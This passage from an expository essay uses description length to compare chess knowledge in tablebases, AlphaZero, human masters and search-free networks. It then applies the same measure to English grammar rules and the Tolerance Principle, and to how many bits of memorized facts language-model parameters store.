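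### Every ending with seven pieces

For positions with few pieces, programmers have completed this calculation and stored the results in *endgame tablebases*. A program can build a table in four steps:

1. Mark every checkmate as a loss for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as a win if any move leads to a position marked as a loss.
3. Mark a position as a loss if every move leads to a position marked as a win.
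4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first. *Op1*, by the chess website Lichess, puts the number of legal seven-piece positions at about 420 trillion. The full set of tables for up to seven pieces takes about 17 tebibytes, or 150 trillion bits. That is about a third of a bit per position, whereas recording each result separately as a win, draw or loss would take up to 1.6 bits. The results therefore contain a good deal of regularity. Even so, the compressed tables are billions of times longer than the program that generates them.

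Rare exceptions account for much of the computation. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board nearly always becomes a queen, but occasionally the best result requires a rook, bishop or knight. To solve every position with a king, rook and three pawns against a king, rook and pawn, a program must work out 175 eight-piece endings, compared with eight if pawns could only become queens.

Players can get much of the practical benefit of a full table from a small part of it. Lichess now offers 63 tebibytes of results for eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way. Such positions make up only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players actually reach, because every game starts with eight such pairs of pawns. Lichess says full eight-piece tables will not be available soon.

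Short rules can have consequences that even experts struggle to find. In one position from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, moving a bishop to the corner would have drawn the game. No one showed this convincingly until about thirty years later.

### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Finzi and colleagues use it to show a gap in the classical measures of information. For Kolmogorov complexity, the gap follows from a limit on what any calculation can add:

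K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here x is the input, f is the calculation and c is a constant. If x is the rules of chess and a random seed, and f is the learning program, the right side is small, as it was for the self-taught Go network. By this measure, and by Shannon entropy, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. But its weights fill megabytes, and it worked out openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces, and played better than any human.

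Epiplexity includes a time limit, which resolves the puzzle. Repeating the training would take thousands of hours on specialised chips, so the weights contain structure that a player with a few minutes per move couldn't derive from the rules.

As with rule 30, the order of the data matters. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on Lichess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final board, which a program can work out by playing through the moves. The other gave the final board first, so the network had to infer moves that could have led to it. With little computation, the two formats gave similar results. With more computation, the board-first games were harder to predict, but the networks learned more structure from them.

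The researchers then trained both kinds of network further on two new tasks. The board-first networks were no better at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but they were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues think that working back from the final board forced the networks to represent positions in more detail. They also warn that learning more structure does not guarantee better results on any particular task, and the puzzle result supports this. The two versions of the data contain the same games, and a short program can convert one into the other, so the length of the shortest description can't explain the difference.

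### Sixteen pieces in five seconds

Human players also lack time for the full calculation, and psychologists have studied what they learn instead. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but pick better ones to consider. He also showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares.

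Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly from real middle games with 24 to 26 pieces, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scrambled the pieces, skill made no difference, so the master did not simply have a better memory. All three players did worse on the scrambled positions than the beginner had on real ones.

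The master did worse than de Groot's players, probably because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions, the master got 81 percent of the pieces right, the amateur 49 percent and the beginner 33 percent. The master recognised the games that four of these positions came from, but recalled those four positions hardly any better than the others (83 percent against 79), so remembering whole games can't account for the master's advantage.

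Chase and Simon proposed that the master sees familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, and remembers each group as a single item. This would explain how someone who can hold only a handful of items in mind can recall twenty pieces. The players tended to put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses, and Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks.

The scrambled boards separate knowledge of chess from general memory, but the experiment can't show that this knowledge makes a player strong. Good recall could be a by-product of years of play. The experiment also tested only one player at each level, although de Groot had found the same pattern.

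### Counting the chunks

Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated the size of a master's library with a computer simulation of the memory test. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the program starts from a conspicuous piece and uses a branching series of tests to check whether the pieces around it form a pattern in its library. If they do, it stores a label for the pattern and moves to another piece. It can hold at most seven labels, which it decodes to rebuild the position.

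The program recalled positions about as well as a good amateur. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its library to estimate that matching a master's recall would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. The figure usually cited is 50,000.

Each piece in a chunk is one of 12 kinds on one of 64 squares, so recording it takes log₂ 768 = 9.6 bits. A chunk of four or five pieces takes about 43 bits, and 50,000 chunks take about 2.2 million bits, or 270 kilobytes. This estimate is rough and leaves out the moves and plans that go with each chunk, which would add to the total. The library is much longer than the rules of chess, but about 70 million times shorter than the seven-piece tablebases, which give perfect answers for only a small part of the game.

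The psychologist D. H. Holding argued that the estimate was too high, because a player could use the same chunk wherever the pattern appeared on the board. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that experiments show that chunks are tied to particular squares. For example, players recall mirrored positions less well. But apart from castling, the rules of chess are the same when left and right are swapped. A program could store one version of each pattern and generate the other, so if people store both, their library is larger than it needs to be.

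Gobet and Simon accept two of Holding's other criticisms, that experts store positions in long-term memory faster than the original theory allowed and that their chunks are larger. The chunks had looked smaller in Chase and Simon's experiment because their master could pick up only as many pieces at once as fit in one hand. When players rebuilt positions on a computer instead, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces.

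Their revised account, *template theory*, says that a chunk develops into a template if the player meets it often. A template has a fixed core and slots for the parts that vary. A template with three slots and four possible fillings for each replaces 64 separate patterns, so a library of templates is shorter than a list of everything the player can recognise.

In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Gobet (1997) proposed that templates also help players look ahead, by letting them think in terms of types of position as well as single moves. In a simulation with 150,000 chunks, meant to approximate a grandmaster, 62 percent of the moves considered came from templates, 23 percent from chunks and 15 percent from general heuristics. These figures come from the model, and nobody has measured them in people.

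### Recognising moves and looking ahead

Holding believed that strong players are better mainly because they search and evaluate better. In a 1982 experiment, Holding and a colleague gave players scrambled positions. Skill did not predict how well they remembered the pieces, but it did predict how well they searched for the best move. This is hard to explain if experts simply recognise good moves on the board in front of them. Gobet and Simon answer that familiar patterns can appear a few moves into the search. The experiment does not rule this out, because it tested memory only for the starting position.

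Fast games offer another test of how much chess skill depends on recognising patterns, because they leave less time to search. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that results in blitz chess, with five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ratings. This figure doesn't measure how much of chess skill is recognition, because people who recognise patterns quickly may also search well, and five minutes still allows some search.

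Other evidence from fast games suggests that search matters to chess skill. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) found that the stronger player's advantage shrinks as games get faster, both online and in world championship matches. It concludes that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. However, hurried players may also make more random slips, which would shrink the advantage even if search played no part.

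Researchers have read the same figures in opposite ways. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that top grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds. They called the difference substantial. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that cutting the time to less than a sixth had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5 percent, which could just as well show the power of recognition. He concedes that no one can tell which reading is right without a theory that predicts how large the increase should be.

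Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, tried to measure search more directly. They used a simpler game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. Their model of a player scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a line, and explores the most promising continuations. It also leaves out some features at random. They fitted the model to each person's moves and took the length of the best line in the model's search as that person's planning depth.

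Thirty people played five sessions and improved by 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player rated 90 points above an opponent scores about 63 percent on average. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The accuracy of the players' feature weights did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, both planning depth and the accuracy of the weights, which had started lower, increased with practice.

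This design can separate search depth from the weights that players give to features, as long as the model includes the features that people use. But it can't show that recognition is unimportant. Experts were also better at rebuilding positions from memory, particularly the features in the model, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that quicker recognition leaves time to examine more positions. When people had 20 seconds per move instead of five, they planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more.

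The game also has few features to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect feature knowledge to matter more in chess, where many features are not obvious. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that the players learned to search deeper, but describe the game in the study as relatively simple.

### Strong chess without explicit search

Researchers can turn off search in a computer program, which they can't do in a person. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict how the chess program Stockfish would rate each legal move. The 15 billion training examples took about 24 years of Stockfish's computing time to produce. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without exploring any replies.

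It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers also compared it in a tournament with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built in a similar way. Those two programs each have one network output for proposing moves and another for evaluating positions.

| Program | Elo using suggested moves only | Elo using evaluations only | Elo with search |
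|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, the teacher | – | – | 2711 |

A search of 400 steps made AlphaZero and Leela between 440 and 693 points stronger, so what these networks had learned did not replace search. The network trained on Stockfish's ratings also remained about 400 points below Stockfish.

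Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorization because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that the network has never seen. The network also solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. This evidence rules out only a memorized list of whole positions. A large library of partial patterns would also work on new boards, as it seems to do for human masters. The network could also be looking ahead inside its layers, and there is some evidence that related networks do this.

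Larger networks played better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and roughly doubling the size after that added only 40. We would expect this if the extra parameters stored increasingly rare patterns, though limits in the training could produce the same result.

Networks have improved since then. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network design that raised Leela's strength by more than 100 points and helped it beat Stockfish in top computer tournaments, where both programs search. The same design also predicts human moves better than any other available. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a version of Leela's network that, without search, won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

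Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think "grandmaster" is too strong a word for networks that play without search, and they prefer "master". The evidence of these networks' strength comes mostly from online blitz or from games against other programs, and nobody has tested them in slow games against strong players.

They also trained Leela's released network further through self-play without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, improved more on puzzles but lost about 260 points in playing strength, so it would score about 18 percent against the original. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a network plays whole games.

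In 71 percent of the puzzles that the original network failed, it ranked the right move second. The extra self-play mostly fixed near misses like these, and it fixed no puzzles where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5 percent. The training seems to have reordered the network's existing candidate moves rather than added new ones.

### Large libraries and slow brains

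Gobet and Simon apply the estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 chunks to expertise in any complex field. But the number comes from simulations of chess memory, so it is at best a rough guide to other fields. Medicine, unlike chess, has no known page of rules from which someone could work out every diagnosis, even with unlimited thought. A doctor's large library of patterns could therefore reflect the subject itself as well as the limits of the doctor's brain.

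In chess, the rules are shorter than the large library of patterns and determine every answer, so the library is not the shortest description. People need the library because they search slowly. A master typically examines fewer than a hundred positions before moving, while a computer can make up for missing knowledge by examining far more. Stockfish relies on a great deal of search, using a specialised network to evaluate positions quickly. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its April 2026 rating as 3652 and Leela's as 3444.

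None of this shows that a short, fast method exists. The mirror-image experiments suggest that people could manage with a smaller library, but halving 50,000 chunks would still leave 25,000. For a player who can examine only a hundred positions, the shortest description of how to play well may well be a large library of patterns, even though the rules of chess are short.

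## English: grammar, exceptions and statistical models

Nobody wrote down the rules of English before people began to speak it, so linguists have to infer them from what people say. Most of the rules they find have exceptions. English has a short description only if the exceptions are few and the rules cover most of what a speaker knows.

### The past tense

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed. The ending sounds different in *loved*, *liked* and *hated*, but the last sound of the verb determines which version to use, so the rule stays short. It also works for new verbs such as *google*. Speakers have to learn the irregular verbs separately. A few have a past tense unlike any other, such as *go* and *went*, while others fall into loose groups, such as *sing*, *ring* and *sink*.

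Yang (2018), in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, reports that five million words of speech addressed to children contain 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 are irregular. If storing one past form takes ten bits, listing them all takes 10,220 bits. A description that uses the rule "add -ed" needs about 550 bits to mark which verbs are irregular, 1,270 to give their past forms, and perhaps 200 for the rule itself. The rule saves about 80 percent, and most of what remains describes exceptions, as it did for the addition table with 500 mistakes.

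Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that handled both regular and irregular verbs without an explicit rule. It had 460 input units, which stood for short sequences of sound features in the verb, and 460 output units for the past form. After training on 420 verbs, it gave the right past tense for many verbs of both kinds, and during training it made some of the same errors as children. Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that linguistic rules may be only convenient approximations. But their network was not a short description of the past tense, because it had 460 × 460 = 211,600 adjustable connections, or about 500 for each verb it was trained on.

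Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network was a poor account of what people do. It produced *membled* as the past tense of *mail*. It also received only the sound of a verb, so it could not give different past tenses to *ring* and *wring*. In a later letter, they wrote that they had never claimed such networks could not in principle learn the rule. They wanted to know which theory was true of people.

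Experiments with invented verbs gave them some support. People readily accept *splung* as the past tense of *spling*, which resembles existing irregular verbs, but not *nust* for *nist*. They add -ed just as readily to the odd-sounding *ploamph* as to the ordinary-sounding *plip*. This suggests that people use a general rule for regular verbs and compare irregular ones with words they remember, whereas the 1986 network relied on similarity for both.

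McClelland and Patterson defended networks by arguing that if the past tense were a strict rule, children should acquire it suddenly, and it should apply regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. According to their summary of the evidence, children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and both sound and meaning affect how people use it. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) said it was not clear which side had won, but the rule saves 80 percent of the bits in either case.

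### How many exceptions a rule can have

Yang's *Tolerance Principle* gives an exact limit on exceptions. Children will extend a rule that could apply to N words if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. If there are more exceptions, children memorize the words one by one. For N = 1,000, ln N is 6.91, so the limit is about 145. For the 1,022 verbs it is 147, and the 127 irregular verbs fall below it.

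Yang derives the formula from the time it takes to find a word. He assumes that speakers search a stored list in order of frequency, and that a word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Searching a list of 1,000 words then takes 1,000/H steps on average, or about 134, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 = 7.49. If there is a rule, speakers check the exceptions first and apply the rule when none of them matches, so they check all e exceptions before producing a regular word. The rule is therefore faster if e is below roughly 134. Yang replaces H with ln N, which is a little smaller, and gets 145.

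A rule can have many more exceptions than Yang's limit allows and still shorten the description. If each form takes ten bits, a rule with 500 exceptions among 1,000 verbs saves about 4,000 bits compared with listing every form. If Yang is right, children sometimes memorize words that a shorter description would cover with a rule, because the rule would slow them down.

The limit also falls as a share of N, from 40 percent of 10 words to 14.5 percent of 1,000. A rule can therefore fail as vocabulary grows. English speakers say "assign them a task" but not "donate them a book". Among the 40 most frequent verbs of this kind, 10 don't allow the pattern, just under the limit of 11. Among the top 50, 16 don't, which exceeds the limit of 13. This would explain why young children say things like "I delivered you pizzas" and later stop.

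Yang also describes an experiment in which children learned nine invented nouns. When five nouns shared a plural ending and four were irregular, almost all the children used the ending for new nouns. When three shared it and six were irregular, none did. Both results fit Yang's limit, which is about 4.1 exceptions for nine words, but they also fit the simpler idea that children extend an ending if most words take it.

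An experiment with 14-month-olds is harder to explain that way. Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, played infants 16 sentences, some of which followed a rule for changing the word order. The infants learned the rule when there were 5 exceptions but not when there were 6. Most of the sentences followed the rule in both cases, and the predicted limit is 5.77 exceptions.

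Yang admits that the principle works better than it should. With the exact value of H, the limit for nine words is 3, so the children with four irregular nouns should not have extended the ending to new nouns. In one version of the experiment, the five regular nouns were also the most frequent. This made the rule slower than a plain list, but the children still adopted it. A sharp threshold may well exist, but search time does not seem to explain it.

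Critics dispute several other parts of the theory. Goldberg (2018), in *The sufficiency principle hyperinflates the price of productivity*, objects to the companion sufficiency principle, which counts words that a learner has not yet heard with a rule as possible exceptions. Under this principle, someone who knows 1,000 nouns that could follow *pre-* would have to hear about 855 of them with the prefix before coining a new *pre-* word. Goldberg thinks existing words largely explain why people don't apply rules more widely. People don't say *youngness*, for example, because they already have *youth*.

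Researchers also have some freedom in how they apply the principle. None of the five German plural endings covers enough nouns to pass the test, so Yang divides the nouns by gender and final sound and applies the limit to each group. With enough ways to divide the words, some division is likely to work. To guard against this, Yang requires separate evidence that children already know the categories. In *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle* (2023), Yang adds that frequency was never supposed to be the only factor.

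Adults behave differently from the children in these experiments. In *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025) taught adults an invented language with two plural endings. When the adults added endings to new nouns, they roughly matched the proportions they had seen, but slightly preferred the ending they had seen on a larger number of rare nouns. The Tolerance Principle ignores how often each word occurs, so it doesn't predict this preference.

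The result also implies that many words in the long tail of English are products of rules. A speaker who applies a rule to a new word creates a rare word, which makes other speakers more likely to extend the rule again. A dictionary that lists *dingbatty* and the rule for -ness doesn't need an entry for *dingbattiness*.

In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) trained small language models on sentences made of three invented words followed by the same words in a different order. Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, without a significant drop at the threshold of N/ln N. The models also needed thousands of sentences to learn a kind of rule that infants learn from fewer than ten. These results are evidence that the models learn differently from children, so they don't count for or against Yang's account of children.

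### An estimate of 1.5 megabytes

Endings are only a small part of what an English speaker knows. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a rough estimate of the whole:

| Kind of knowledge | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 |
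| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 bits | 12,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Syntax | structures of 111 sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.56 megabytes. Meanings account for 96 percent of it and syntax for less than 0.01 percent.

Mollica and Piantadosi measured how predictable each sound in a word is. Encoding a word takes 43 bits on average with a model that uses only how common each sound is, and 16 with one that also uses the previous three sounds. They guessed that a better model would bring this down to about 10. Sound patterns therefore compress the list of words considerably, though these figures leave out the bits needed to describe the patterns themselves, which a two-part code would include.

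The estimate for meanings treats each word as a region in a space with 300 dimensions. Before learning a word, a child knows only that its meaning lies somewhere in the space. Learning it narrows the possibilities by about one bit per dimension, judging from the distances between words in the WordNet database. The estimate for frequencies comes from a test in which 251 people guessed which of two words was more common. They were right 76.6 percent of the time, about as well as if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which would take two bits per word.

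The syntax estimate counts the ways to group a sentence's words into nested pairs. A three-word sentence has two groupings, (A B) C and A (B C), so identifying the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, which takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main structures of English. They doubled the number of sentences for their upper estimate, which came to 1,394 bits.

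This is probably far too low. The groupings don't show which words are nouns, which phrase is the subject, or why "she walk" is wrong. The method also assumes that learners already know that sentences consist of nested pairs. That may be reasonable for estimating what a child has to learn, but a complete description of English would have to include whatever knowledge children start with. A list of 111 correct groupings also can't be used to analyse a new sentence, as a grammar can.

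The figure for meanings is uncertain too. It depends on the number of dimensions, and it is calculated as if each word were learned separately, although knowing what *dog* means presumably makes *wolf* easier to learn. The formula also seems to give half the correct value, because it uses the standard deviation of each region where it should use the variance. The estimate leaves out several kinds of knowledge, such as intonation and which words usually go together.

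The finding that words take far more information to learn than syntax is much more certain than the estimate of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate a lower bound for words by supposing that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to match each one to a word. There are 40,000! ways to do this, and choosing one takes about 554,000 bits, which is still about 400 times their highest estimate for syntax.

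### Explaining a language and predicting it

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, then at Google, advised researchers to stop trying to write elegant theories of language. Neat formulas like F = ma had not worked for understanding language, so the three recommended accepting its complexity and learning from large amounts of text. They mention an English grammar of more than 1,700 pages that is still informal and incomplete.

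A grammar that long is hard to reconcile with Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 697 bits, but much of it consists of examples and explanation. Suppose a page holds 3,000 characters, each character compresses to about one bit, and one percent of the text states rules that can't be shortened. The rules would then take about 50,000 bits, which is seventy times the estimate but still less than half a percent of Mollica and Piantadosi's total.

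The linguist Noam Chomsky wants a theory of the rules of grammar and of why human languages have such rules. At a 2011 symposium, he criticised the idea of success as "approximating unanalyzed data". In his view, a model could reproduce what people say very accurately and still explain nothing.

In one of Chomsky's examples, "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with *she*, however many times the speaker repeats *ever*. A grammar captures this with one rule about subjects and verbs. The subject is too far back for a statistical model that predicts each word from the previous two, and such a model would also need a table of 10¹⁵ probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

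Norvig (2011), in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, accepts this criticism of such tables but not of statistical models in general, which include grammars that attach a probability to each rule for building phrases. He also thinks that theorists often prefer simplicity to accuracy, as with the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of text, "I before E" alone is right 79 percent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 percent, because words like *science* and *society* are so common. A table of all four-letter sequences would be far more accurate, but it would offer no concise insight into spelling.

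Language could still have a compact theory despite the success of statistical models, because a model can be both statistical and compact. Norvig points out that Newton's law of gravity is a trained model, since physicists estimate its constant from data. Large models show that the grammars written so far leave out a great deal that helps with prediction, but much of that is not grammar.

Chomsky and Norvig also try to explain different things. Chomsky wants to describe the system that makes a sentence grammatical, while Norvig also wants to account for how likely people are to say it. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but the same words in reverse order are not. Chomsky argued that statistics could not capture this difference because neither sentence had ever occurred. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books published before 1955, and it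 rated the first sentence about 10,000 times more probable than the second. The model can also rate both as much less likely than "Effective green products sell well", while a grammar doesn't measure likelihood.

Predicting sentences like the last one requires knowledge of words, products and people. A perfect grammar might take only 50,000 bits and still predict text badly without an enormous list of such facts. Chomsky's claim that syntax has a short theory is therefore compatible with Norvig's claim that no short theory will predict what people write.

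Large language models sharpened the dispute. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Piantadosi argued that these models learn grammar from text without built-in grammatical principles and are better theories of language than those of Chomsky's school. The linguist Roni Katzir replied that they are poor theories of human language, partly because they don't separate what is grammatical from what is likely or explain why human languages have so much in common.

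Piantadosi's argument is strongest against the claim that nobody could learn grammar without innate knowledge of it. It is weaker as an account of how children learn grammar, because they hear far fewer words than a large model reads. Neither argument shows how long a description of grammar has to be.

### Languages that people could not learn

Katzir's point about what languages have in common suggests testing whether language models learn *impossible* languages as easily as real ones. Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks the patterns that all human languages seem to follow, for example by placing a word according to a count of the other words in the sentence. If models learn both kinds equally easily, they can't explain why people speak only real ones.

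Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, altered English text to make several impossible languages and trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on each. The models learned ordinary English fastest. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar result for small GPT-2 models. Their final prediction error was 0.83 on normal English, 1.63 when negation depended on whether a count was odd or even, and 1.81 on reversed sentences. Each figure comes from one training run, so how much they would vary between runs is unknown.

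Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from this kind of experiment. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the models of Kallini and colleagues learned some of the impossible languages easily. The hard one was a language that shuffled the words of each sentence at random. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) builds on the same method and concludes that language models do not distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Human grammars work with phrases, and the linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not compared their impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases.

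Description length helps to interpret these results. Shuffling a ten-word sentence at random can add as many as log₂(10!) = 21.8 bits that no learner could predict, so a high error on such a language is no evidence of a humanlike bias. Reversing every sentence, or shuffling all sentences of the same length in the same way, adds only the length of the short program that does it. Any difference in difficulty must then come from how the model learns or how much computation it can do, as with the two formats for chess games, so it isn't evidence about whether English itself has a short description.

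### Rules or remembered words

Adjectives are a better place than verbs to look for the boundary between rule and list, because English has two common endings for turning them into nouns. *Selfish* gives *selfishness* and *available* gives *availability*, but adjectives in -ive and -ous vary. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, counted these nouns in the text on which GPT-J was trained. If each noun counts as one choice between two endings, their figures show how much uncertainty remains once the adjective's own ending is known:

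| Adjective ends in | Nouns in -ity | Nouns in -ness | Bits left per noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | 0 |
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | 0.42 |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 0.93 |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 0.94 |

A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing that an adjective ends in -ish therefore settles the choice, while knowing that it ends in -ive or -ous barely helps predict it. For those adjectives, either some finer distinction determines the choice or speakers have to remember it word by word.

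Hofmann and colleagues gave GPT-J 200 invented adjectives and compared its choices with those of two simpler models. One derives rules from the training text, and the other compares a new word with similar words in memory. For adjectives ending in -ish and -able, the two models made identical choices, so those words could not show which model was closer to GPT-J. For -ous, the best version of the memory model agreed with GPT-J 70 percent of the time, and the best version of the rule model 66 percent. For -ive, the figures were 69 and 66 percent, a difference too small to be reliable.

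The rule model predicts -ity for the invented adjective *pepulative* because most adjectives in -tive take that ending. The memory model gives more weight to adjectives that closely resemble it, such as *manipulative*. The training text contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* 26 times, so the memory model predicts -ness, as GPT-J does.

The stronger evidence comes from real words. GPT-J was more confident about nouns it had seen often than about rare ones, even for adjectives in -ish, where the rule has no exceptions. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it stores the individual nouns and does not use rules for any of these endings. It does seem to store the nouns, but the claim that it uses no rules is less certain, because a network could learn a rule and also store its common results. In either case, one line in a description of English can generate all 1,502 nouns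 in -ishness.

People also seem to rely on remembered words. When 22 English speakers chose endings for the invented adjectives, the memory model matched their choices best if it counted each known word once, however often it occurs. GPT-J and the later GPT-4, by contrast, behaved more as if every occurrence counted, so a few very common words could outweigh many rare ones. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the speakers on only 44 percent of the adjectives in -ive and 40 percent of those in -ous, which is worse than guessing.

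The amount of text may matter more to language models than the complexity of the grammar. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2026) tested models on invented words in several languages and found that a language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar. Larger communities generally produce more text to learn from, so a language with few speakers can be harder for a model than a widely spoken one with longer rules.

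## Facts about the world: what can only be listed

Unlike *selfishness*, which a rule can produce from *selfish*, a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. If all 365 dates are equally likely, each birthday takes log₂ 365 = 8.51 bits. Births are slightly more common at some times of year, but knowing this saves only a small fraction of a bit per birthday. Ten million birthdays therefore take about 85 million bits, or 10.6 megabytes, even if the receiver already has the names in order. That is almost seven times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of all the information an English speaker learns about the language.

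Given enough computing time, a program could work out the chess endgame tables from the rules of the game. More time doesn't help with the birthdays, because nobody has rules for working them out.

### How much a parameter can hold

A network that can recall these dates has to store them in its parameters. To measure how many parameters this takes, Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. They calculated how much a model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct names and facts. For example, there were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date carries about 16 bits. If a model gives the correct date a probability of one in four, it lacks 2 of those bits and has stored the other 14.

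Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The shape of the network made little difference. When the training text contained seven words of junk for every useful one, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. It fell by only a factor of two when the useful text began with a marker, similar to the name of a reliable website.

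Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No string could help predict another, so the number of bits a model saved in encoding them was the number it had memorized. As the researchers added strings, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

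Morris and colleagues attribute the lower figure of 2 bits to quantization (rounding the parameters after training). This seems mistaken, because Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits before any rounding and found that rounding to 8 bits did not lower the figure. A more likely reason is the amount of training. The random-string models were trained on about two billion strings, counting repeats, so a model with 7 million parameters and just enough strings to fill it would have been trained on each one more than 50,000 times. The kind of data probably matters too. The biography models also had to learn how English sentences express the facts, and the 2 bits don't include that. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the random-data method with a different set-up and got only 0.78 bits per parameter, so no single figure for bits per parameter holds universally.

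| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters for ten million birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 24 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact met 1,000 times | 2 | 43 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact met 100 times | 1 | 85 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 108 million |

These figures cover only the dates, and a network would need more parameters to store the names. Even so, ten million birthdays would fill only a small part of a model with billions of parameters.

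Estimates for world knowledge as a whole vary much more. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate by other researchers that memorizing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters if the model went through the data 100 times.

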